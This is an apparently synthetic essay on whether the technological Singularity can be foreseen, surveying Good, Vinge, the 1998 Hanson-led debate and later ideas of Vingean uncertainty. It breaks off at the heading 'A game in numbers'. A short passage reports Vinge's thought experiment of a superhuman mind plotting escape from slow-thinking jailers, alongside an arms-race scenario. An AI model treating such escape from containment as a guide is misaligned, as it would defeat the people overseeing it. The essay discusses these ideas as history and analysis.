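# Can the Singularity Be Usefully Envisioned? What Can Be Predicted, What Can Be Ruled Out, and the Anthropomorphic Error

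## What the Singularity is, and what it means to envision it

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is the change in human affairs that many futurists and computer scientists expect to follow the creation of an intelligence greater than human. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point at which a smooth, simple description fails, such as the centre of a black hole, but the technological Singularity does not require anything to become infinite. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who gave the word its present use, added the claim that people who live before the change cannot know what the world will be like after it. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about that claim since the 1990s. Planning for the Singularity is close to pointless if the claim is true, but if it is false, believing it may have kept people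 from a good deal of useful thinking.

The term is older than Vinge's use of it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, writing in memory of his friend John von Neumann, recalled a conversation about technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, dates the comparison with black holes to a one-page article Vinge wrote for the magazine *Omni* in 1983.

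### Good's argument and Vinge's claim

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good published the argument behind most later versions of the Singularity. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People who quote him often leave out that condition.

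In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected that progress would then be much faster, partly because the new minds would make still better minds, and that we would have to discard our old models of the world. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

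Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence could arise: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, people and computers could become so closely linked that they count as one superhuman mind, or biological improvements could enhance the human brain. He considered the superhuman mind essential. Without it, he thought, faster devices would only produce more technical riches than anyone could properly absorb.

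### Three schools under one name

The word soon took on many other meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature. One was the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people have in mind. Another was infinite progress in finite time, which he noted hardly anyone finds plausible. Some critics wanted to abandon the term, and AI alignment researchers no longer use it much, according to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety.

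The most useful classification of ideas about the Singularity comes from a short post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). He distinguished three schools of thought and separated each school's modest core claim from its strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Technology follows smooth curves, so we can say fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
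| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make a future different in kind from the past | Predicting such a mind takes a mind at least as good, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Better minds build better technology, which in turn builds better minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits intervene | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

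The core claims support one another, but the strong claims are incompatible. Suppose someone predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out any such prediction, and the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because it assumes that progress will keep its human pace after humans have stopped setting it.

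This sorting narrows the dispute over prediction. The core claim of the event-horizon school is that the future will be far stranger than most science fiction. A reader can accept that and still think we can know things about the future. Few of Vinge's critics deny the core claim, but they do deny that the future is "absolutely" unpredictable.

The strong form of the intelligence explosion is a claim about *k*, the average number of further improvements that one improvement sets off, which could in principle be measured. If *k* is below one, a single initial improvement produces a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, which is two if *k* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. Machines can therefore speed up their own development a great deal without an explosion. If *k* stays above one, only physics limits the total. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, where a small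 change in a similar number separates a warm reactor from a bomb.

To show that an intelligence explosion is under way, someone would have to find that each improvement in AI keeps leading to more than one other of similar size. Even a very high share of AI research done by machines would not show this, because a laboratory could hand all of its research to machines and still find each round of improvement smaller than the last.

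### The 1998 discussion

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson ran the most sustained early test of Vinge's idea by inviting 34 people to criticise it in writing. He complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that the thousands of conversations about the idea had rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He hoped to get better criticism by focusing everyone on a single author's version.

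Thirteen of the 34 invitees responded, including Hanson himself, the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and Sandberg and Yudkowsky, who were both near the start of their careers. Good, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec and Freeman Dyson were invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to each comment, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments.

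In his replies, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence looks like a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is much weaker than the claim that we cannot see past the Singularity at all. He said his intuition still favoured the stronger version, though he admitted he had no decisive argument for it.

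During the email debate, Hanson tried to pin down why Vinge expected such rapid change. He paraphrased Vinge's reasoning as the claim that rates of progress rise with the speed of the processors involved, and invited others to attack it. People mostly preferred to discuss their own versions of the Singularity. By 16 September Hanson had given up, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

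I think the exchange achieved more than Vinge acknowledged, because it shifted the argument from whether anyone could build a human-equivalent machine to whether the Singularity is unknowable. Vinge was used to audiences who doubted the first, but he observed that these commentators most often objected to the claim of unknowability. They were hardly a cross-section of scientific opinion, and few of them were sceptical about machine minds, but this helped them address what can be foreseen if such minds do arrive.

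### Why fast change and great intelligence do not add up to ignorance

Bostrom's comment divides the concept into three claims. Verticality is the claim that technological development at some point becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far beyond ours come into existence. Unpredictability is the claim that past a certain point we can foresee nothing, or nothing beyond what follows directly from physics. Vinge appeared to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if only two came true, we should say that there had been no Singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom acknowledged that this is a question about words, but people who leave it open talk past one another. In a partial answer, Vinge said he regarded Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence, reasoning mostly by analogy with past progress.

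Unpredictability could be false even if the other two claims are true, because the three claims are about different things. Verticality concerns a rate, Superintelligence concerns an ability, and Unpredictability concerns what we can know before the Singularity. A demolition crew cannot follow what happens during the second in which a tower comes down, but it knows very well where the rubble will lie. We can also predict some results of abilities we lack. A patient who could not perform an appendectomy may still have good reason to expect that the surgeon will remove the appendix and that the patient will survive.

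The first two claims, that very clever machines will arrive and that change will then be quick, don't imply the third without an extra premise, such as that only an equal mind can predict a mind. Vinge had reasons for believing something like this, and they deserve separate consideration.

Bostrom also stressed that Unpredictability is a strong claim. It means that we cannot know what the world will be like after superintelligence, not just that we know little about it now. One sound prediction would refute it, even if we still knew little else. Bostrom offered the candidate prediction that a superintelligence would send out a wave of colonisation, spreading through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. A defender of Vinge may reply that nobody living before the Singularity is entitled to Bostrom's confidence. That may be right, but the defender then needs a reason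 to doubt this particular prediction, and the speed and cleverness of the new minds are not such a reason.

Bostrom argued that if we were convinced that nothing could be known about what follows the Singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well, because we could not connect our actions now with what happens then. This shows that hardly anyone holds Unpredictability consistently, though the claim may still be true. Vinge did not hold it consistently either. His 1993 essay compared humanity to someone who sets off an avalanche and can still choose where to push, even if the right push is hard to identify. In 1998 he called speculation about superhuman minds "a matter of life and death" in the event of a soft takeoff, a transition that takes years or decades.

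### What counts as a prediction

Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". Few predictions are nearly certain, like tomorrow's sunrise, so he called a future predictable to the extent that we consider some possibilities more likely than others. In his example, nobody could be certain before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who looked at the available evidence could assign a very high probability to it.

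This makes predictability a matter of degree. If four possible futures each have a 25% probability, we have no prediction. If the probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, we have a weak prediction, and if they are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, we have a strong one. Assigning a possibility a probability close to zero is an *exclusion*, a prediction about what will not happen. Nielsen thought people could at least attempt exclusions for a world under superintelligent machines.

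The definition also causes trouble for anyone who wants to call the future wholly unpredictable. Suppose we give equal weight to two possibilities, that humanity dies out or that it survives. Extinction then has a probability of one half. If we split survival into a future where people remain in charge and one where they do not, and weight all three possibilities equally, extinction has a probability of one third. The two figures cannot both be right, so nobody can assign equal probabilities under every way of dividing up the future. Someone who believes in total unpredictability has to defend one particular list or refuse to assign probabilities at all. Vinge did neither, and his claim that progress will be *much more rapid* once superhuman minds drive it is a prediction about the period he said we could not foresee.

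Nielsen's standard is low, though. A prediction that favors one outcome by 51 to 49 meets it but would rarely be useful. To be useful, a prediction has to bear on a choice somebody could make differently and favor one outcome strongly enough to matter to that choice.

### Six things that "envisioning" can mean

Much of the disagreement about whether anyone can envision the Singularity comes from using "envision" to mean different things. The most demanding meaning is predicting specific events. Yudkowsky's summary of the event-horizon school illustrates the difficulty with chess. To predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, you have to play at Deep Blue's level. If envisioning the Singularity meant predicting specific events, Vinge would clearly be right that it can't be done, but most attempts to envision next year's politics would fail by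 the same standard.

Forecasting an outcome requires less knowledge, since the forecast need not explain how the outcome comes about. Bostrom's forecast of a wave of colonisation, for example, does not describe the ships. Ruling out a possibility requires even less. Nielsen's leading example was faster-than-light communication, which, given special relativity, would allow messages into the past. Physicists have strong reasons to think such communication is impossible, regardless of who attempts it.

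One can also predict what would follow from an event without knowing whether the event will happen. In his replies, Vinge suggested that if two states race to build military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed wins for good, and the final stage is very fast, then both sides will take very big chances in the last hours. He thought this might lead to a real extinction. A government could act on this prediction today, even though such a race may never happen.

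Understanding how a mind works is different from predicting what it will do, and may not yield any forecast. Vinge described a superhuman whose conscious mind is no deeper than a person's but rests on enormously more complicated unconscious processes, making it resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. A reader can understand this design and still have no idea what the superhuman will do in a particular situation.

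People who say that the future is unimaginable most often cannot imagine how its inhabitants' lives would feel from the inside. Bostrom's example was a universe that its rulers have arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. We could know their aim, and perhaps even work out what physical structures would serve it, and still be unable to imagine the experiences it contained. In that respect posthumans might be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish. Bostrom thought that unaugmented humans could still usefully predict many aspects of posthumans' behaviour.

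## Vinge's case that the future becomes unknowable

Vinge never laid out his case as a formal argument, but his essay, interviews and replies to critics fit the following reconstruction:

1. Once minds far more intelligent than ours exist, they will drive events.
2. No mind can understand another that is far more intelligent than itself. Superhuman minds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish.
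3. To predict what happens in a world, we have to understand the minds that drive it.
4. So our models fail when superhuman minds arrive, and nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards.

Vinge's conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that prediction requires understanding. That assumption is doubtful as a general rule, since Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from centuries of records without knowing what causes an eclipse.

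Vinge did argue that superhuman minds would be in charge. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes him as saying that humanity would leave centre stage and other intelligences would drive the world. In 1993 Vinge gave two reasons why people could not prevent this. A ban would be useless because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that whoever holds back only lets somebody else get there first. Locking up the new mind would also fail. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Each week for the jailers would give the prisoner about 19,000 years to plan an escape.

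That prisoner only thinks faster than the jailers, an advantage Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach one human insight in a thousand years of dog life. The goldfish analogy is about strong superhumanity. A sped-up person might get far ahead of us within an afternoon, but she would share our concepts, so we could follow a record of her thoughts given enough time to read it.

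Vinge kept using the analogy for years. During the 1998 email debate he said the coming change would be about as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee "(or a goldfish)". In a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he remarked that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon. The choice of animal matters because a chimpanzee living among people learns to read their moods and guess some of their intentions, while a goldfish learns little more than when food arrives. If we are like the chimpanzee, we are badly placed to understand superhuman minds, but we can still understand something about them.

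Vinge also gave a reason that does not depend on comparisons with animals. Superhuman minds might communicate over very fast links, copy and merge parts of themselves, and enlarge or shrink their own self-awareness. Our ideas about people, including good and evil, assume separate minds that communicate slowly, in words. If minds are no longer separate, it is unclear what would count as keeping a promise or committing a murder. This argument is better than the goldfish comparison because it identifies particular concepts that might fail and explains how. As Hanson pointed out, however, Vinge reached it by applying existing knowledge of minds and computers, so he was himself foreseeing a little of the future he called unknowable.

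### The opaque wall and Vinge's law

According to Vinge, science-fiction writers ran into the difficulty first, because writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. A writer who extrapolates carefully soon arrives at machines as intelligent as people, and then has to say what happens next. Writers could once put the incomprehensible parts millions of years away. Galactic empires might have belonged to posthumans, but Vinge wrote that now even interplanetary ones did. In a talk that Broderick described in *Excerpts from The Spike*, Vinge asked what engineers would build five months after a human-level machine, or what the machine itself would build.

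The novelist's version of this argument is known as Vinge's law. An author cannot write a character much more intelligent than the author, because the author has to think of the character's brilliant plans, and anyone who can do that is as clever as the character.

Novelists have ways around Vinge's law that help show what it covers. An author can spend a month on a reply that the character gives in a second. A detective novelist can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, so that the detective appears to reason faster than anyone could. An author can also skip the reasoning and report that a character's plan worked. But an author cannot write out a train of thought that he or she would be unable to follow. Vinge's law therefore applies to showing a superior mind's reasoning step by step, and a forecaster often needs much less than that.

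The wall that writers reported is better evidence that the future is hard to write stories about than that it is unknowable. Damien Sullivan, one of the thirteen commentators of 1998, imagined human beings dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities". He observed that a novelist would have nobody left to write about, while an economist might see only a modest rise in GNP.

Vinge feared that we would be unable even to imagine the future's possibilities, which goes beyond ordinary failures of forecasting. In July 1998 a member of the Extropians list noted, in *Re: The Singularity*, that people in 1798 could not predict 1898 either, and that science-fiction writers are routinely wrong about the future. Vinge's claim is stronger, and harder to support by pointing to writers who got stuck, since another writer may think of something. Vinge himself kept writing by setting *A Fire Upon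 the Deep* in a galaxy where, in some zones, the laws of nature keep minds from becoming superhuman, so people can still have adventures there.

### Hanson: goldfish cannot think abstractly about anything

Hanson objected to the goldfish analogy's assumption that intelligence is a ladder and that a creature can't understand anything much higher on it than itself. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems, which do a few things well, and general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims and eventually compute a very wide range of results. Goldfish are restricted systems. They don't understand people, or even other goldfish, because they seem to have no abstract thought at all.

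Our ancestors crossed that line when they acquired general language. Hanson suggested that the complications of who said what about whom in large tribes may have led to this. Once a creature has crossed the line, its understanding of the general nature of another mind depends mostly on how much it knows about minds, and people have whole sciences of the subject. Hanson also pointed to quantum computers, which researchers had learned a great deal about after only a few years of serious thought.

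A defender of Vinge can answer that there may be another threshold above us, and that we might be as unaware of it as goldfish are of the one they failed to cross. Hanson can reply that the theory of computation, on which he relies, describes no more general kind of machine that anyone knows how to build. But that theory deals with what a system can compute, and a person may be unable to understand something that a computer can work through.

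His evidence that generality is enough was also thin. He wrote that even some very stupid programs can understand nearly anything if someone explains it in enough detail, and he mentioned CYC, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, as a system that needs less explanation. Such a program can store a sentence and draw correct inferences from it while missing most of what a person would find important in it. If we understood superhuman minds only as well as CYC understood people, Vinge could fairly say he had been right.

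Hanson saw little reason to think that new concepts of mind could not be explained to us, or that we couldn't develop them ourselves. But before the Singularity nobody can explain them to us, so we would have to develop them in the time we have. That may be enough time if superhuman minds come two centuries after the first human-level machine, but if they come two weeks after it, Hanson could be right about what people are able to understand and it still wouldn't help anyone plan.

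Hanson added that the limits of one person are not the limits of humanity, since groups already manage systems too complex for any member to grasp. On the email list, Sullivan went further and argued that a large company is already a superhuman intelligence, because no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 and a chief executive's decisions draw on far more prior thinking than one person could do. We can predict such companies fairly well; for example, an airline will mostly fly its timetable. But companies are an easy case, because they consist of people with motives we share and they publish their timetables.

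### Finney: what an insect can predict about a person

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, considered a harsher comparison than Vinge's, in which posthumans are to us as we are to insects. People often infer from it that trying to analyse posthumans is hopeless, since insects understand nothing about human society. Finney replied that insects probably don't understand anything, so we learn little from the comparison until we replace "understanding" with something that insects have.

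Insects have a working model of their surroundings, though it comes from evolution and involves no thought. A butterfly finds flowers, rests when it needs to and avoids large animals. Some people catch butterflies, so the butterfly's model is correct about people at its own simple level of detail. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do better still, having lived off human beings for thousands of years without knowing what a human being is. By analogy, we might never understand a posthuman's thoughts and still draw some simple, correct conclusions about its behaviour.

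This is the most damaging of the 1998 replies to Vinge's argument because it disputes the unstated assumption that we cannot predict what we cannot understand, rather than the goldfish analogy. Even a creature with no understanding can make some predictions.

This may offer little comfort, because natural selection fitted insects to a world full of large, dangerous animals long before people existed, removing the insects with bad models. Animals without that preparation have done much worse. The dodo had lived on Mauritius without large predators, showed little fear of the sailors who arrived around 1600, and died out within about a century. Our position is closer to the dodo's than to the flea's, because nobody alive before the Singularity has practice living alongside superhuman minds.

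Insects also want to know very little. A butterfly needs only to recognize a large moving thing and fly away, but an ant colony has no way to foresee that a builder will pour concrete over its nest next spring. People would like to know whether humanity survives and who will be in charge, which are more like the ants' problem than the butterfly's. Finney's argument doesn't show that we can predict what we most need to.

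### Sullivan: a difference in memory and speed

In his own comment, Sullivan was answering enthusiasts, including Yudkowsky, who expected superintelligences to think thoughts that people inherently cannot. He doubted that such thoughts exist, citing the universality of computers, which Alan Turing established in the 1930s. With enough time and memory, one fairly simple kind of machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure that any other computer can. A person with pencil and paper can do what that machine does, so if a superintelligence is a computer program, a person could in principle work through everything it does.

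He thought his opponents were inconsistent on this point. The Church–Turing thesis holds that universal machines can compute whatever any procedure can. Hanson (1998), in another post titled *Re: The Singularity*, quotes him as saying that his opponents use this thesis to argue that a computer could be intelligent, and then suppose that the resulting intelligence does something no such machine can do.

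Sullivan compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes, which is a difference in degree. A difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and he had seen no sign of anything that surpassed us in that way. A superintelligence might find our most advanced theorems as obvious as we find counting, and could explore further from there. But a broad-minded person with enough time and desire to learn could probably still understand what it found.

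His own example shows the trouble with this. Sixteen megabytes is 4,096 times as much as four kilobytes, and a program written for the larger machine will usually not run on the smaller one. In principle, the smaller machine could do the same work if its owner fed it the data piece by piece from an endless supply of tapes, but it would be too slow to be useful. A person working through one step a second on paper would need about 32 million years to follow one second of work by a machine that performs a thousand trillion steps a second.

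A person can also carry out the steps without understanding them. A clerk who checks a proof symbol by symbol, following written instructions, may finish without knowing what the theorem is about. Sullivan's argument depends on the further claim that a person can always find a shorter description that makes sense of the steps, and universality does not guarantee this.

He said that a person would need data as well as time. Data are the larger problem for anyone trying to foresee the Singularity, because the program whose steps we might patiently follow does not exist yet. The list member who wrote about 1798 acknowledged this kind of limit, suggesting that our understanding of a supermind might resemble an early Intel chip trying to crack codes that a vastly better chip changes every day. The understanding would be real, but out of date by the time it came.

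Universality counts against one version of Vinge's claim, that superhuman minds will have kinds of thoughts that we can never understand. It is a very weak objection to the version that matters for planning, that we won't understand those minds in time. Sullivan himself allowed for something similar, a "practical singularity" in which beings that think a thousand times faster than we do arrive and overwhelm us.

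### A wall or a horizon

Another objection in the email debate came from Michael Lorrey, who argued that the Singularity is like a horizon, always in the future. People become more capable as they approach it and can see further ahead, so they never reach a point where they can't predict anything. Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen commentators, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, and different observers have different horizons. He thought most people already had no usable model of the technological world around them.

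Vinge agreed that "horizon" is the more accurate word for what someone who becomes superhuman would see, but he kept "singularity" for two reasons. Human minds had been flexible enough to absorb the changes beyond earlier technological horizons, and he expected this change to be of a greater kind. A horizon also suggests that the same traveller arrives on the other side, which he doubted. When a four-cell embryo becomes a child, the child in a sense includes the embryo, but it would be odd to say that the embryo now sees further.

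This exchange narrows Vinge's thesis to what people can know beforehand, while they are still unaltered. Lorrey may well be right that participants will understand each stage as they reach it, but that would not help a legislature that has to pass a law now.

### Nielsen's three hypotheses

Hanson, Finney and Sullivan concentrated on whether people could understand or predict superhuman minds. Nielsen also questioned whether such minds would take over. He thought Vinge's conception needed three separate hypotheses:

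- The Dominant AI Hypothesis: within a few decades there will be AIs that dominate every area of life on Earth in which human superiority has mattered.
- The Incomprehensibility Hypothesis: if dominant AI arises, we cannot make predictions beyond that point.
- The Defeatist Hypothesis: technology will make possible anything that the laws of physics allow, so trying to predict is pointless.

Nielsen considered it highly questionable that superintelligent machines would become dominant. Very intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the ability to run other people's lives. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Either humans or bacteria can be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition, because they mostly seek different things. If superintelligent machines settled into a niche that people hardly use, large parts of human life would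 go on much as before and would be as predictable as they are now.

Vinge liked Nielsen's comparison to bacteria. He agreed that human and superhuman minds might coexist, and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. But he objected that even if the greatest minds leave for better places, "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind in ours. This seems a strong reply, because Nielsen's hopeful case requires every superhuman mind able to compete with us to be uninterested in doing so, and a single exception might be enough to undermine it.

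Vinge's conception does not really require the Defeatist Hypothesis. If AIs dominate and we can make no predictions about a world they dominate, his conclusion already follows. Defeatism is better treated as a separate argument for the same conclusion, based on technology rather than minds. It holds that anything might become possible, and therefore anything might happen. Nielsen answered that we do not yet know what physics permits, so even someone who accepts the premise has a great deal left to find out. The inference is also poor, since being able to do something does not make an agent likely to do it. A billionaire could buy almost any house in the country, but we can still guess that they won't buy the one next to the sewage works.

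### If nothing could be known

Bostrom points out that full Unpredictability would leave us no reason to steer the Singularity. This does not refute the thesis, but it affects how we should act while the question is open. Suppose someone is 90% sure that nothing can be known about the world after the Singularity. If they are right, no present action has a foreseeable effect on that world, so this possibility gives them no reason to prefer one action to another. All their reasons come from the remaining 10% chance that foresight is possible and some choices are better than others. With a great deal at stake, even a 10% chance may outweigh most other concerns. Someone nearly convinced by Vinge should therefore still plan as though he were wrong, unless planning would take too many resources.

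Bostrom's conclusion also overlooks a possible reason for delay. Someone who knows nothing about the world after the Singularity has no reason to prefer one way of entering it to another, but may have a reason to enter it later. If they like their life now, each year of delay gives them another year of it.

*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about whether the Singularity will happen on the border between two kinds of forecast that the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished. Technological predictions describe what people must do to get a result, such as how thick to build a sea wall, while prophecies describe what will happen whatever people do. Someone who believes that the Singularity is inevitable and that nothing can be known about what follows can only prophesy. Vinge came close to prophecy in 1993, when he wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it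 will. But in 1998 he made a technological prediction about how the speed of the transition affects its result, when he said that a slow one would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one.

Sandberg was concerned with how the claim affects discussions. Well before he drew up his longer list, he distinguished three kinds of singularity. In the Transcension, we become something completely different and unknowable, through augmentation or by moving our minds into computers. The Inflexion Point is where the long S-shaped curve of progress begins to level off. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which events become too strange for us to predict or understand.

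He considered the Transcension the most dangerous of the three ideas because it is the most overwhelming. He said that many discussions of it end with the remark that we cannot predict anything about the world after the Singularity, just as religious believers end an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". People who see the change as destiny may also feel helpless.

Hanson directed the same complaint at Vinge. He wrote that the word "unknowable" had stopped a great many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point, and that many of Vinge's fans regularly scolded others for trying. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

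Neither man offered evidence beyond his own experience of such conversations among a few hundred enthusiasts, so it is hard to say how much thinking the idea prevented. Vinge's claim does not have to end inquiry, since it led him to write several novels and brought thirteen people together to argue about it. Sandberg's comparison does fit a person who answers every prediction with "we cannot know", because that answer lets them ignore the reasons for a particular prediction, even if those reasons are good.

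### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge took the criticism well. He called the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" the mild form of his thesis, and thought it was still very credible. The claim is only that progress would become less understandable than before, so it could be true even if we still understood a good deal.

Vinge also conceded several specific points. He said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's claim that a creature with human-level thought can understand higher levels in a general way, if perhaps slowly. He gave some reasons for doubting it, then apologised because several of them depended on assumptions about superhuman minds, particularly analogies with distributed systems, which are networks of computers that work on a task together. Processes in such systems start, merge and vanish all the time, and he later wrote on the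 email list that if some of them had human-level minds, the notion of a self would become strange.

Vinge was right to apologize, because he was using a partial description of superhuman minds to argue that we cannot describe them. His argument works only if that description is roughly right, in which case we already know something about such minds. At most, it shows that we can foresee the kind of strangeness but not the details, which is close to what Hanson believed.

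Vinge told Sullivan that he did not expect superhumans to discover first causes or compute with infinite numbers, though such feats no longer seemed starkly impossible to him. He told Nielsen that he had once suggested that people after the Singularity could attain any goal they could state and objectively measure, and he granted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that nobody can attain. He also said that a more level-headed view, like Hanson's, had grown more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

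In 1998 Vinge chose a careful wording that he was prepared to defend against critics, but he kept the strong version as an intuition. In an interview with Blaschke he called the world after the Singularity "intrinsically unknowable" to people on our side of it. In 2008 he told Orban that he probably leaned more strongly than most people toward the view that we cannot see beyond the event horizon.

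Hanson asked for a rebuke, but Vinge defended speculation instead. He said it was fun, as well as a matter of life and death in a soft takeoff. He also told Brin that scenarios suggest symptoms to watch for, even if none of them comes true as written, and then illustrated this at length.

His illustration began in 2050, with analysts explaining why it had always been obvious that the Singularity could not happen. He supposed they would cite a rule he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount, so a thousandfold increase would add only about ten times that amount, and large software projects would keep failing because of their complexity.

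Vinge then asked how to distinguish this future from one with a Singularity. If engineers went on designing systems deterministically, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods for very powerful machines, the Singularity was likely on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the strongest systems in animal terms. Fourteen years later, in 2012, neural networks began their rapid rise in AI research. Engineers train these systems on examples rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, which is close to what he told people to look for. His prediction was good, but it concerned only the approach to the Singularity.

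### Whether the remaining claim was too vague

On the second day of the email debate, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He found it hard to object to "less understandable", and he granted that future technology might allow styles of thought radically different from ours. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that, given a billion years, our descendants could become very hard to envision. Vinge expected the same change within a few years of the first superhuman AI, so Hanson came to see timing as the central issue.

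He saw two problems with the idea that faster processors bring faster progress. Economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and in the twentieth century computers had become far faster without much increase in growth. Finney replied that computers might still be too weak to make a difference, and that their effect could appear only above some threshold. Vinge did not address the argument in detail. When he reposted his two-point summary on 16 September, Hanson concluded that it contained no concept specific enough to focus a debate. Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast change would come, but left them out of his definition and was unwilling to defend them.

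Even an ally, Yudkowsky (1998), agreed in part. Five days earlier, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, he had written that Vinge's paradigm was correct but too abstract, and that a debate would need a specific model with assumptions people could challenge. He drew a different lesson, that others were free to supply the model, because he thought Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it. He added that the participants could investigate facts about the Earth, but could not find out what Vinge meant unless Vinge wanted to spend a lot of time on the question.

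Hanson was right about the wording, because "qualitatively less understandable" does not specify which parts of the world would be less understandable, to whom, or by how much. It is hard to think of an observation from 1998 that would have counted against it. He was less fair in summing up Vinge's view as big changes when superhumans arrive, which leaves out the claim about understanding. Only that claim distinguished Vinge from other enthusiasts, and most of the commentators had attacked it.

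Vinge did commit himself on some points. In the same message, he ranked the possible outcomes. He put a very hard takeoff, spread over many small networked devices, first, and no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software, second. He gave little argument for the ranking, but it was definite enough to dispute.

A little work could have made the mild claim debatable. Each decade, someone could ask forecasters the same kinds of questions about events five years ahead, then compare scores across decades. If the scores fell as machines took over more of the research, that would be some evidence that progress was becoming less understandable. The strong claim was already debatable, since a single sound prediction would refute it.

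## Predicting outcomes without predicting actions

Finney's insects get some things right about people without understanding them. Yudkowsky and other AI theorists later worked out more exactly what a weaker mind can foresee about a stronger one, and they began by conceding much of Vinge's argument. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play.

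The article's example is Deep Blue. If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play the world champion at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves it would make. Its programmers could not play nearly that well, so they cannot have predicted its moves, at least not without a computer's help. They gave up that ability when they built a program that played better than they did.

They still knew that Deep Blue would try to win, and had good reason to think it would usually succeed. *Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but fairly sure what its actions will achieve. As a chess program improves, we become less able to guess its next move but more confident that it will win. According to LessWrong, a forum where much of this theory appeared, this contradicts the view that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own.

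A thought experiment from the same forum article illustrates how you can be sure where a process will end while being unsure of every step. On each turn, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves. If there are 20 and you have no idea which is best, you might give each 5%. An imaginary program called RandomBlue then picks its moves at random using your probabilities. On any single turn, your predictions for the two programs are the same, but you expect Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose to any decent player. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something good that you missed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

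We can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it only because we can't work out all the consequences of what we know. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, points out that if a reasoner could work out all those consequences, knowing that an agent will act rationally would be the same as knowing what it will do. People can know that Deep Blue's moves will be good without knowing which moves are good.

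### A game in numbers

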